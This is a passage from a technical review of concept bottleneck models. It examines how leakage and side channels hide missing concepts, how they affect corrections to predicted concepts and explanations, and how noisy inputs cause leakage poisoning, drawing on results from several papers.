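| ISIC | 8 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 76% |

The residual takes the whole embedding as input in every case, but it adds anywhere from 1.5 points on HAM10000 to 16.0 on CIFAR-100. The 6.5-point gain on ISIC is uncertain because the result with the residual has a standard error of 5.6. The concepts-only model falls 11.1 points below the original on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 below it on ISIC, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the two models as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

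On COCO-Stuff, ISIC and the two CIFAR sets, the original model is a linear classifier on the same embedding, so a linear residual could match it exactly. The remaining gaps of 0.2 to 2.1 points must come from how the researchers fitted the residual.

The small gaps on CUB and HAM10000 do not prove that those vocabularies are nearly complete. Each underlying network had already learned the same task, so the concept scores, which are computed from directions in its embedding, can contain a lot of label information. When the researchers applied the HAM10000 network and the same eight concepts to ISIC images, the gap grew from 1.6 to 8.5 points.

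They also repeated three of the tests with larger vocabularies, taken from a database of common-sense facts and turned into directions with CLIP.

| Dataset | Concepts | Concepts only | With residual | Residual's gain before | Residual's gain now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 206 | 83.3 | 87.4 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527 | 60.0 | 69.1 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 822 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

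The larger vocabularies cut the residual's gain roughly in half, while the final scores rose by no more than 1.1 points. The larger vocabularies may contain better concepts, or their additional directions may preserve more of the embedding regardless of their names, as with random phrases. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a way to check this by replacing a post-hoc model's concept directions with random ones and training a decoder to reconstruct the network's original activations from the resulting scores. If the reconstruction is accurate, the scores have kept the information despite having no meaning, and a residual would have little left to add.

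A small gain from a residual can therefore have several explanations. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* reports only minor average gains for the same design on other datasets, but the vocabulary may already be good, the concept scores may already leak, or the underlying network may not be able to do much better on the task.

### How large is the hidden loss?

On CIFAR-100, using 170 concepts alone loses 18.1 points of accuracy. The residual recovers 16.0 of them, leaving a loss of 2.1 points in the final accuracy. With 527 concepts, the loss is 10.1 points, and the residual recovers 9.1. Someone who saw only the final accuracies would find losses of 2.1 and 1.0 points and could not tell that the 170 concepts alone support 8 points less accuracy than the 527.

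These figures depend on whether "concepts only" means switching off a trained model's channel or training a model without one. In the four-species example, suppose that a channel encodes the species and the label predictor ignores the wings. Switching the channel off reduces accuracy from 100% to 25%, but a model trained without a channel would reach 50%. The 75-point drop measures how much the first model depends on its channel, and only 50 points of it are unavoidable with this vocabulary.

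Leakage makes the hidden loss look smaller than it is. The joint clothing model has no side channel, so comparing its accuracy with the channel on and off would give a hidden loss of zero. Yet it scores 31.2 points more than is possible with the true concepts alone. The post-hoc models also use soft scores, so part of the 52.0% they reach on CIFAR-100 without a residual may already depend on unnamed information. In that case, the hidden loss is more than 16.0 points.

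Poor concept predictions and weak label predictors have the opposite effect, because they lower the concepts-only accuracy for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary. The clothing test roughly separates these losses from the limits of the vocabulary. Better concept predictions could in principle recover 2.9 of the 35.3 points that the channel adds, which is the gap between the model without a channel and a classifier given the true concepts. The other 32.4 points are beyond what the eight concepts can support, and they correspond to an average of less than 1 bit per picture.

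## What use of the bypass shows about missing concepts

When a model becomes more accurate by using a side channel or leaky concept scores, the gain doesn't by itself show that its vocabulary lacks a concept. If the vocabulary is complete, I(Y;X|C) = 0, and nothing computed from the photograph can add label information to the true concepts. But a trained model works with predicted concepts, which contain errors, and its label predictor can compute only certain functions of them. Training also rewards accuracy and usually doesn't penalise use of the channel. Any of these can lead a model to bypass a complete vocabulary.

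### Label predictors that are too simple

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. The earlier wing-and-beak task that no weighted sum can solve follows this rule, which Debot and Marra use as their example. A linear label predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" when the result is positive. To be right for all four combinations, it needs

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 when one concept is present,

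b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 when neither or both are.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear predictor is right 75% of the time. A side channel can raise accuracy to 100%, but so can a small neural network that receives only the two concepts.

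Debot and Marra found the same problem on digit addition, where the concepts also determine the answer. Their linear models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. These models give each possible sum its own yes-or-no output. The output for 9 must be "yes" for 0 + 9 and 9 + 0, and "no" for 0 + 0 and 9 + 9. Both pairs of additions have one 0 and one 9 in each position, so a linear layer gives both pairs the same total score. The first two scores therefore cannot both be positive while the other two are negative.

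This limit depends on how the model chooses its answer. Suppose it instead gave each possible sum k the score 2k(a + b) − k², where a and b are the two digits, and chose the sum with the highest score. A linear layer can compute these scores from the digit concepts, and the highest score is at k = a + b, so the same concepts would be enough without a side channel.

The model that selects rules from a rulebook also failed to add digits from the concepts alone, although logical rules can express the addition. A sum of 9, for example, takes ten rules, one for each pair of digits that adds up to 9. Debot and Marra supplied rules from decision trees fitted to the true concepts and let the model learn three more. The model then reached near-perfect accuracy with almost no dependence on the side channel. The concepts had not changed, so the earlier dependence must have come from how the model learned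 its rules.

A linear layer is expressive enough for many standard tasks. If every class k has a fixed pattern of concepts, pₖ, a linear layer can compute the score 2pₖ·c − ‖pₖ‖², which is highest for the class whose pattern matches c. So it can separate any classes that have different patterns, including the 200 species in the usual version of CUB. Parisini and colleagues confirm that a linear label predictor is almost perfect on that dataset when it receives the true concepts.

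### Predicting concepts separately or in sequence

Suppose a photograph shows that an animal has either fur or scales, with a 50% chance of each. A concept predictor that treats the two separately gives a 25% chance to both and 25% to neither. A hard model that draws values from these predictions gets an impossible combination half the time. A soft model avoids this because its label predictor can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean together.

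In the sequential method of Havasi and colleagues, the probability of a set of concepts is

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x,c₁) × … × p(c_K|x,c₁,…,c_K₋₁).

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. The researchers tested this on CUB and on the hospital scores, using a complete concept vocabulary for each. In the table, "all concepts" is the share of cases where a model predicted every concept correctly.

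| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard, separate | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

Predicting concepts in sequence recovers 2.2 of the 3.2 points that separate the hard model from the best soft one on birds. On the hospital scores, it recovers the whole gap and slightly more. Anyone who compared only the soft models with the separate hard one could have blamed the vocabulary for a fault in the concept predictor. The comparison on birds is imperfect because the hard models use a small neural network as the label predictor, while the soft ones use a linear layer.

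The sequential model's species accuracy on birds nearly equals the share of photographs for which it gets every concept right. This would happen if the first few concept predictions narrowed the choice to one species and the rest followed from that species' typical features. Saralajew and colleagues found this shortcut in other models. So some of the recovered accuracy may not come from reading each feature better.

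### Weak supervision and scores with room to spare

In the table above, the joint model with λ = 0.01 predicts all 112 bird concepts correctly for only one photograph in a thousand, yet it identifies the species correctly 82.1% of the time. Its set of concepts is complete, but its training puts little weight on them.

Parisini and colleagues used their CTL and ICL scores to measure how leakage changes with λ on synthetic and real datasets. Leakage fell as λ increased but levelled off above zero. On a synthetic tabular task, models exceeded 90% accuracy in only three of five runs at very high λ values of 10, 20 and 50. On computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, leakage rose again when λ was very high.

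At low λ, models that pass on unbounded scores leaked about as much as models that pass on probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the models with unbounded scores, and the lowest leakage they could reach was higher.

A model can also use a side channel just because it has one, as Debot and Marra's more flexible models did on digit addition. When the researchers penalised use of the channel, these models stopped using it and remained accurate. If a model passes this test, its vocabulary was sufficient for that accuracy. A model that loses accuracy may still have a sufficient vocabulary, because a linear model loses accuracy on the same task with the same concepts.

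The fully linear models that Tapli and colleagues tested with random strings bypass any vocabulary, whether complete or not.

### Two faults with the same symptoms

Parisini and colleagues created both faults deliberately, removing concepts in one experiment and making the label predictor too simple in another. The table shows a label predictor's accuracy when it receives the true concepts. In the last column, the vocabulary is complete, but the researchers added products of concepts to the rule for the label, and a linear layer may be unable to reproduce those products.

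| Dataset | Complete | Concepts removed | Accuracy after removal | Linear layer, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 100% | 1 of 3 | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic flat shapes | 100% | 2 of 5 | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| Synthetic solid shapes | 100% | 2 of 6 | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 100% | 90 of 112 | 83.6% | – |
| Skin lesions | 99.9% | 8 of 18 | 84.0% | – |

They then trained soft bottlenecks at three levels of λ. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the changed rules increased it in 7 of 9.

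The second result is weaker than it looks because a linear layer can compute the rule printed for the synthetic table. That rule, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2, requires the third concept and at least one of the other two. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 with a threshold of 2.5 give the same labels. The 68.7% must therefore reflect incomplete training or a rule other than the printed one. Three of the nine comparisons use this dataset. The exclusive-or example still proves that a label predictor can be too simple.

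An incomplete concept vocabulary and an overly simple label predictor both lower accuracy and raise the same leakage scores, so researchers cannot tell from the scores which fault is present. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a flexible predictor succeeds where the linear one fails, the linear one was too simple. If even the most flexible one does poorly, the vocabulary is probably incomplete. It helps to compare the result with that of a network that takes the photograph as input, since noisy labels would lower the accuracy of both.

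This test requires true concept labels, which vocabularies written by a language model usually lack. Tapli and colleagues propose a measure that works without them. They compute how similar each image is to every concept phrase, turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and calculate their entropy. Low entropy means that a few phrases stand out, which suggests that the vocabulary is relevant to the images but does not show that it is complete. In the four-species example, a vocabulary containing only "dark wings" misses half the label information, yet its entropy is 0, the best possible value, because the single phrase always has probability 1.

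### A gain that proves a gap, and one that does not

Marcou and colleagues tested their model with and without 20 residual units, on full and reduced vocabularies. They used CUB and AwA2, which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
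| Without residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| With residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Unrestricted network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The residual adds less than one point with the full vocabularies, but 19 points on birds and 23 on animals with the reduced ones. Only the gain on animals proves that the model uses information from outside its vocabulary.

A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts reaches 76.2% accuracy. Some kinds of animal share the same pattern of concept values. Each kind's pattern is fixed, so the linear classifier is unlikely to be what limits accuracy. The model with a residual reaches 91.8%, so it must be using information that the nine concepts do not express.

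On birds, the model with a residual stays well below the 84.9% accuracy that the 22 true concepts support, so predicting those concepts perfectly would have raised accuracy more than the residual did. Some of the residual's gain probably comes from replacing the 90 concepts the experimenters removed. But the accuracies alone could also be explained by a residual that only makes up for errors in predicting the remaining 22. Accuracy above what the true concepts support, as in the clothing test, is much stronger evidence of missing concepts than a large gain below that level.

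### A spare unit that does not learn the missing concept

In the toy problem of Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts are true. The model has annotations for only two of them, so we know which concept its vocabulary lacks.

The two named concepts determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third concept. Their true values therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, not the roughly 83% that Mahinpei and colleagues give as the maximum. AUC compares each positive case with each negative one. The two concepts disagree in half the positive cases and half the negative ones, so a quarter of all pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the maximum AUC is 1 − 0.25 / 2 = 0.875.

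A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly this AUC. A joint bottleneck with units for only these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy above 90%, so its scores must have contained information about the third concept. Each of the two units predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with about 0.65 when the model had annotations for all three.

Here the leakage does reveal a missing concept, but a free unit did not reliably learn it. One likely reason is that any signal that settles the undecided cases lowers the label loss. The loss can be equally low whether the unit learns the third concept, the label itself, or a signal that matches the third concept when the other two disagree and is arbitrary otherwise. A free unit can therefore restore accuracy without showing which concept is missing.

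Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to prompt experts to review the concepts. If soft scores predict the label better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as "is 4" and "is 5" were for odd and even digits. Or they may be relevant but too broad, in which case an expert could divide them into more useful ones.

### Turning residual directions into words

A residual made of several units poses a further problem. Suppose it computes the scores r = Uf from the image's features f, and the label predictor multiplies them by weights V. For any invertible matrix A,

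VUf = (VA⁻¹)(AU)f,

so a different set of units, AU, gives exactly the same predictions. One model might have separate units for dark wings, a, and a hooked beak, b. Another might have units for a + b and a − b, neither of which a person could easily name. The predictions do not favour one over the other.

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose among such directions by pulling them towards CLIP's word vectors. The starting vocabulary combines general concepts with words that a common-sense database links to the classes. A larger candidate bank contains nouns and adjectives from descriptions of everyday photographs.

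The method first adds a small number of random vectors as residual units. In each training step, it adjusts only the label weights of the named concepts, then freezes those weights and adjusts the residual vectors and their weights. So the named concepts predict as much as they can before the residual units account for the rest.

Next, the method replaces the residual vectors one at a time. It removes one and adds a new vector v, which starts near the average of the named concepts. Training then minimises the label loss plus a penalty of

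α × (1 − average similarity between v and its M nearest candidate words).

The researchers chose α = 0.1 and M = 5. The label loss moves v to where it helps classification, and the penalty keeps v close to words. The process continues until it has replaced every residual vector.

They tested this on CUB and on five groups of classes from LAD, a dataset with attribute annotations. The last column shows how much of the gap the new concepts closed between the starting vocabulary and a linear classifier on CLIP's features.

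| Classes | Starting vocabulary | With new concepts | Annotated attributes | Linear classifier | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% | 70% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% | 35% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% | 73.9% | 75% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% | 70% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 86.7% | 67% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% | 21% |

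On all five LAD groups, the extended vocabulary is more accurate than a bottleneck trained on the dataset's annotated attributes. On CIFAR-10, adding ten new concepts to the 237 existing ones gave 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the linear classifier. On CIFAR-100, adding fifteen concepts to the existing 372 gave 67.9%, compared with 70.0% for the linear classifier.

These gains are probably an upper estimate of how much accuracy the words themselves recover. The penalty pulls each learned vector towards the vectors of words but does not make it equal to any of them, so it can keep useful information that its name does not describe. Each new direction also lets more of CLIP's features through, whatever its name. Replacing each learned vector with the exact vector of its word and measuring accuracy again would test this directly.

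The name of an added concept may not describe what the model uses. The starting vocabulary could not separate some honeybees from dragonflies, or some hawthorns from peaches. After the method added "nectar" for the bees and "rough" for the hawthorns, the model classified these images correctly. "Rough" describes the surface of the fruit. "Nectar" makes sense to a person who knows about bees, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the score may well respond to flowers in the background.

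*Concepts from Representations* (2026) deals with this problem by starting from images. It extracts directions from CLIP's image encoder and collects the images that score highest on each. A multimodal language model then summarises what these images have in common. A language model rates the resulting concepts and is told to give high scores only to those that are visible, help to tell classes apart and do not describe shortcuts such as the background. The method drops the rest.

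Names found this way can still be wrong, because a summary of the highest-scoring images may miss what separates medium scores from low ones. The filter also makes the vocabulary easier to read but less useful as evidence about missing concepts, because a direction that the language model cannot describe well may be the one that carries information no existing word captures.

### Three kinds of gap

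When a bypass raises accuracy, the vocabulary may lack a concept that people already have but did not label, or one that they could name after seeing examples. The model may also be using a feature that has no human counterpart. Any of these can produce the same rise in accuracy, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

An unlabelled concept is the easiest to confirm. A researcher can add the label, retrain the model and see whether the side channel still helps. In the clothing test, the channel barely helped once the seasons were added. But the season labels came from the classes, and adding any concept that encodes the class will make the channel less useful. The test is more convincing when annotators label each picture without knowing its class.

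If people could name a concept once shown examples of it, a plausible name still needs testing. Several people should agree on what the examples have in common, then use that description to label new pictures without seeing the model's scores. If those labels can replace the residual unit with little loss of accuracy, the name captures what the unit contributes. "Rough" might pass this test, but "nectar" might turn out to mean "on a flower". Shang and colleagues chose their names by similarity to a word list, which does not test whether people could apply them.

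None of these experiments can establish that a feature has no human counterpart. A unit nobody can name may mix several familiar features, like a + b and a − b above. The right word may also be missing from the list but already known to a specialist, such as an ornithologist. On birds, Shang and colleagues' new concepts closed only 21% of the gap, and the annotated attributes did better. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot express the fine differences between species and that a specialised list would help.

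People may also fail to see a feature they have an ordinary word for. Skirzyński and colleagues can lower the resolution of their cartoon robots until a network can still detect the type of mouth but a person cannot. Someone who saw only those pictures might conclude that the network was using an alien feature, though the sharper originals would show that it was using the mouth.

Researchers seldom have such an original to consult for real photographs. CUB appears in 72 of the 123 concept bottleneck papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, but its annotations contain errors and missing values. Marcou and colleagues suggest looking for missing concepts in the covariances between named concepts and residual units. For instance, a unit that varies with "webbed feet" and "long beak" might encode something about water birds. However, the same units covaried differently with the concepts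 in the two animal photographs they examined, so a unit's covariances in one picture may not reveal what it means in another.

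## Whether leakage harms interventions and explanations

Critics say leakage and side channels defeat the purpose of a concept-based model because people can no longer rely on correcting its concepts or on using them to explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes both claims, but the same researcher's earlier work found that corrections can fail badly when photographs differ from the training data.

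### What a correction erases

Havasi and colleagues describe a model that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them, but the model can score "fur" higher for cats and "tail" higher for dogs. Suppose the higher score is always 0.95 and the lower 0.90, and the label predictor answers "cat" whenever "fur" scores higher, so that it is always right. If a person now confirms that a dog has fur by raising that score from 0.90 to 1, "fur" overtakes "tail" and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". The answer is now wrong, even though the model had already detected the fur and the person made no mistake.

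Havasi and colleagues tested how often this matters by correcting more and more groups of concepts on CUB and the hospital scores, with complete vocabularies for both. Hard models and independently trained soft models became more accurate. Sequentially and jointly trained soft models quickly got worse, and they still made mistakes when every concept was correct. Their label predictors had learned to rely on differences in the concept predictor's scores that were lost when the scores were replaced with zeros and ones.

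The hard model that predicts concepts in sequence responded best. Correcting a concept late in the sequence should also change the model's view of the earlier ones, so the model draws many sets of concept values with the corrected ones fixed and gives each set the weight

w = product of p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁) over the corrected concepts k.

Suppose the model predicts "fur" before "scales", and a person confirms that the animal has scales. Any set of concepts that contains "fur" gives "scales" a probability near zero, so the set's weight is also near zero and the model drops "fur".

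Correcting a leaky model's concepts can make it less accurate. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained a plain joint bottleneck on the 50 kinds of animal in AwA2 with only nine of the 85 concepts. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.6% when a person supplied the true values of all nine. A small network trained on only those true values, without photographs, reached 76.4%, so the leaky model made poorer use of correct concepts.

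Correcting a leaky model's concepts does not always make it less accurate. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected all 112 bird concepts, the same kind of model's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 98.0%. They also found that every leaky design improved with corrections on this complete vocabulary, though some improved less than an independently trained model. These results are hard to reconcile with the steep declines that Havasi and colleagues saw on the same dataset. The studies used different image networks and training settings, and either could explain the difference. With only 22 bird concepts, however, several of the leaky designs stopped responding to corrections or became less accurate.

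Where the extra information is stored also matters. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the label and make corrections useless. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, models with a channel of unnamed 0-or-1 units still responded to corrections. On the hospital scores, their accuracy after corrections matched that of a model trained on all the concepts. On birds, models trained with only one or two concept groups responded less at first but soon caught up. Corrections don't change these separate units, and training the label predictor on true concepts encouraged it to use those concepts. Not every channel behaves this way. Marcou and colleagues' model with 500 residual units barely responded to corrections until they changed its training.

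### What a user can no longer work out

Leakage can also make an explanation misleading. In the cancer example from Parisini and colleagues, the tumour-grade score also encodes signs of spread. Suppose two patients have tumours of the same grade, but the model gives one a higher score because of signs of spread and so recommends a more aggressive treatment. A doctor who reads the scores would wrongly conclude that this patient's tumour is of a higher grade and that the grade led to the recommendation.

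Havasi and colleagues add that a user would need detailed knowledge of the concept predictor to understand why a small change in one score alters the label. With a separate side channel, the user still doesn't know what the unnamed units represent, but can see that the model has them, and the grade score can keep its ordinary meaning.

### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues against trying to eliminate it, since concept vocabularies are usually incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga says that concept lists written by language models do not solve this, because models that use them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, and because the lists require concepts that people can put into words and a foundation model that knows the field. *AnyBottle* matched an unrestricted network on most of its datasets, which weakens the point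 about accuracy but not the one about specialised fields.

The defence covers a particular kind of leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign. Each concept's representation must split into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Two conditions then apply:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals together supply all the label information that the true concepts lack.
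- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts and C₋ᵢ for their true values. What concept i contributes to the label stays in the part that a correction changes.

Verghese and colleagues' two discrepancies measure how far a model is from meeting these conditions, and both are zero for a faithful "dark wings" score with a separate beak detector. A wing score that also encodes the beak in its exact value cannot meet the conditions, because a correction overwrites the whole number and leaves no residual. So the defence does not cover the type of leakage researchers first described, in which a single score carries the hidden signal.

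Even a model with benign leakage needs a label predictor that uses the concepts. A channel of extra units can meet both conditions for benign leakage while the label predictor ignores the named units. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and correctable.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss:

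label loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × label loss after setting every concept to its true value.

For each training photograph, the model makes its normal prediction, then replaces all its concept predictions with the annotations and predicts again. The new term penalises errors in this second prediction. The term needs only one more pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened a concept embedding model's training by about 10%. As λ_int grows without limit, the method approaches independent training.

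A short proof connects the term to sufficiency. After the replacement, the label predictor sees the true concepts C and the residuals R. The lowest average loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it, and minimising this loss means maximising I(Y;R|C). The residuals come from the photograph, so I(Y;R|C) can be at most I(Y;X|C), and a model that reaches this limit satisfies sufficiency. The proof assumes a label predictor flexible enough to use whatever it receives. It also assumes that corrections change only the concept part, so it cannot show that training produces localisation.

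In the four-species example, a beak detector reduces the new term to zero when the true wing colour is supplied. A channel that encodes the species as a number from 1 to 4 does too, even if the label predictor then ignores the wings. The two models have the same loss, but a person can correct only the model with the beak detector.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks nevertheless tend to learn the correctable version because it is simpler. The true concept is at a known place in the representation, and reading it there should be easier than learning to encode it again elsewhere. There may also be a more direct incentive. Annotations contain none of the concept predictor's errors, so a label predictor that uses them can do better whenever the channel leaves the species uncertain.

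One experiment supports the idea that the new term itself ties units to concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network without any concept loss, chose 22 of its internal units, and set them to the true values of 22 bird concepts when computing the term. The network learned to respond to corrections of these units. Their uncorrected values also came to predict the corresponding concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, although the loss did not directly train them to. Guessing would give 0.5, and models trained to predict the concepts reach 0.94.

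### Birds with 22 concepts and 500 free units

The main test uses the 22-concept bird model with 500 extra units, which reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga found that correcting this model's concepts did not improve its accuracy without the new term, but did with λ_int = 5. After several corrections, the model trained with the term was more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts corrected, so the extra units were still contributing. Average AUC for the named concepts was slightly lower, at 93.65% against 93.90%.

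The term also made leaky models with separate residuals respond to corrections on other data, including nine-concept AwA2 and a set of 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 photographs each. On the scenes, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the residual units at random during training to keep them from memorising the photographs. On AwA2, training with the term made joint bottlenecks that can carry extra information only in their concept scores more accurate than independent models at the start. Their accuracy then fell as corrections were made, because the corrections replaced the scores that held the extra information, as the critics argue.

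The evidence favours the view that a model can use a great deal of unnamed information and still respond to a person's corrections, provided that correcting a concept does not erase that information and that training encourages the label predictor to use the concepts.

### What the largest weights reveal

Espinosa Zarlenga also challenges the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable, arguing that critics have not said how to measure this. The bird models have linear label predictors, so one can compare their concept weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model were also among the top five in the independent model.

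| Models compared | Shared inputs among the top five |
|---|---|
| Two independent models from different training runs | 4.45 |
| Independent model and leaky model with the new term | 4.31 |
| Independent model and leaky model without it | 2.01 |

Two random sets of five from the 22 concepts would share about 1.1 on average, and the leaky model can choose from 522 inputs, so an overlap of 4.31 is meaningful. The new term leads the label predictor to give its largest weights to named concepts, and mostly to the same ones as a model that has only those concepts. The agreement also held for longer lists.

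But the test shows little about how much the 500 free units matter. Suppose five concepts have a weight of 1 each and every free unit has a weight of 0.05. No free unit enters the top five, yet their weights add up to 25, compared with 5 for the concepts. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input, and free units can take any value, while concept scores lie between 0 and 1. If a unit's values grow tenfold and its weight shrinks to a tenth, every prediction stays the same but the unit falls in the ranking.

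Judging by the accuracies, the units appear to matter a lot. If the leaky model's accuracy fell to 47.6% or less with its channel switched off, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change. Its Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of predictions that stay the same without the channel, would then be at most 74.3%. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the top five concepts would not fully explain the answer, however closely they matched those of the independent model.

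Debot and Marra studied a linear model that judges whether a face looks young. They added up all its weights on concepts and all those on side-channel units, not just the largest. When they trained the model for accuracy alone, many of its ten largest weights were on side-channel units. Penalizing side-channel use moved much of the total weight to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Total weight has the same problem of scale, but it would at least reflect hundreds of small contributions.

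### Correcting a model is not the same as explaining it

The disagreement persists partly because a model's good response to corrections is weak evidence about its explanations. Debot and Marra point out that a model can rely heavily on its concepts, and so respond well to corrections, while its side channel still holds much of the information behind its answers.

A model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel. Suppose the four-species model, with "dark wings" as its only concept and a perfect beak detector as its side channel, now misjudges the wings in 10% of photographs. Its accuracy is 90%, and correcting the wings raises it to 100%, so it responds to corrections as well as any model could. But its Sidechannel Independence Score is 50%, the same as with perfect wing scores. A user who sees only "dark wings" cannot tell why the model chose species 1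 over species 2.

In response to this kind of worry, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model with an incomplete vocabulary, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't fully explain why a label is correct, but its concepts can still fully explain why it predicted that label. For example, a hard bottleneck whose only concept is "dark wings" cannot explain why a bird belongs to species 1, but the wing value fully explains the model's answer, right or wrong. Adding the beak detector makes the model right more often, but the displayed concept then explains less of its answer.

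The other, practical argument is that experts also give partial reasons, and a partial explanation of an accurate answer may be worth more than a complete explanation of a poor one. This depends on the user's purpose. A birdwatcher who wants the right name loses little if the explanation is incomplete. But an auditor who has to establish that a treatment recommendation did not depend on something improper needs to know about every input, and a list of five familiar concepts could give false reassurance. Havasi and colleagues similarly would keep the side channel where accuracy comes first and switch it off where a person must know everything that contributed to the prediction.

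### Leakage poisoning

All the corrections so far involved photographs much like those used in training. But people are most likely to step in when something is wrong with the input, such as when an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that leaked information can then spoil the corrections, a failure they call leakage poisoning.

The cause is that a correction can leave in place values computed from the noisy photograph. In a plain bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces all of these values, so the noise no longer reaches the label predictor. Extra units keep their values after a correction. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects one of two vectors, both computed from the noisy photograph. In both cases, the label predictor receives correct concepts mixed with values unlike any in its training data.

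To test this, the researchers added salt-and-pepper noise to each test photograph by changing up to 10% of its colour values to their minimum or maximum. They then corrected concepts in random order. Before any corrections, the models in the table below correctly classified only 5–8% of the noisy bird photographs and 15–20% of the noisy animal photographs. The table gives their accuracy after all concepts were corrected.

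| Model | Birds, 22 concepts, clean | Birds, 22 concepts, noisy | Animals, 9 concepts, clean | Animals, 9 concepts, noisy | Animals, 85 concepts, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint bottleneck | 79.6% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 99.5% |
| Extra units | 87.5% | 24.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% | 99.3% |
| Residual fitted afterwards | 77.2% | 18.4% | 97.0% | 76.0% | 99.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 92.1% | 44.6% | 96.7% | 35.5% | 44.8% |
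| Embeddings trained for corrections | 96.1% | 78.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% | 64.7% |
| True concepts only, no photograph | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 100% |

The bottom row estimates the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, without the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose this as a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. For any set of corrected concepts and any kind of input, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier given only those concepts. On noisy bird photographs, every leaky model in the table fails to meet this standard. The model with 50 extra units is 8 points more accurate than the plain bottleneck on clean photographs but 55 points less accurate on noisy ones.

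A complete set of concepts does not always make corrections effective. The 85 animal concepts are enough to identify every animal, and the models with extra units or a fitted residual recover almost fully once all 85 are correct. The concept embedding model reaches only 44.8% accuracy, because the noise enters through the concept vectors. Training it to respond to corrections raises this to 64.7%, still far below 100%. A model can therefore respond very well to corrections on familiar photographs but poorly on unfamiliar ones.

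These results limit the case for benign leakage. Sufficiency and localisation are defined for a particular distribution of photographs, so a residual that meets them on clean images may not do so on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga regards the safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside, arguing mainly that networks of all kinds learn misleading shortcuts. Leakage poisoning is a more specific problem, since the plain bottleneck with the same corrections does not suffer from it.

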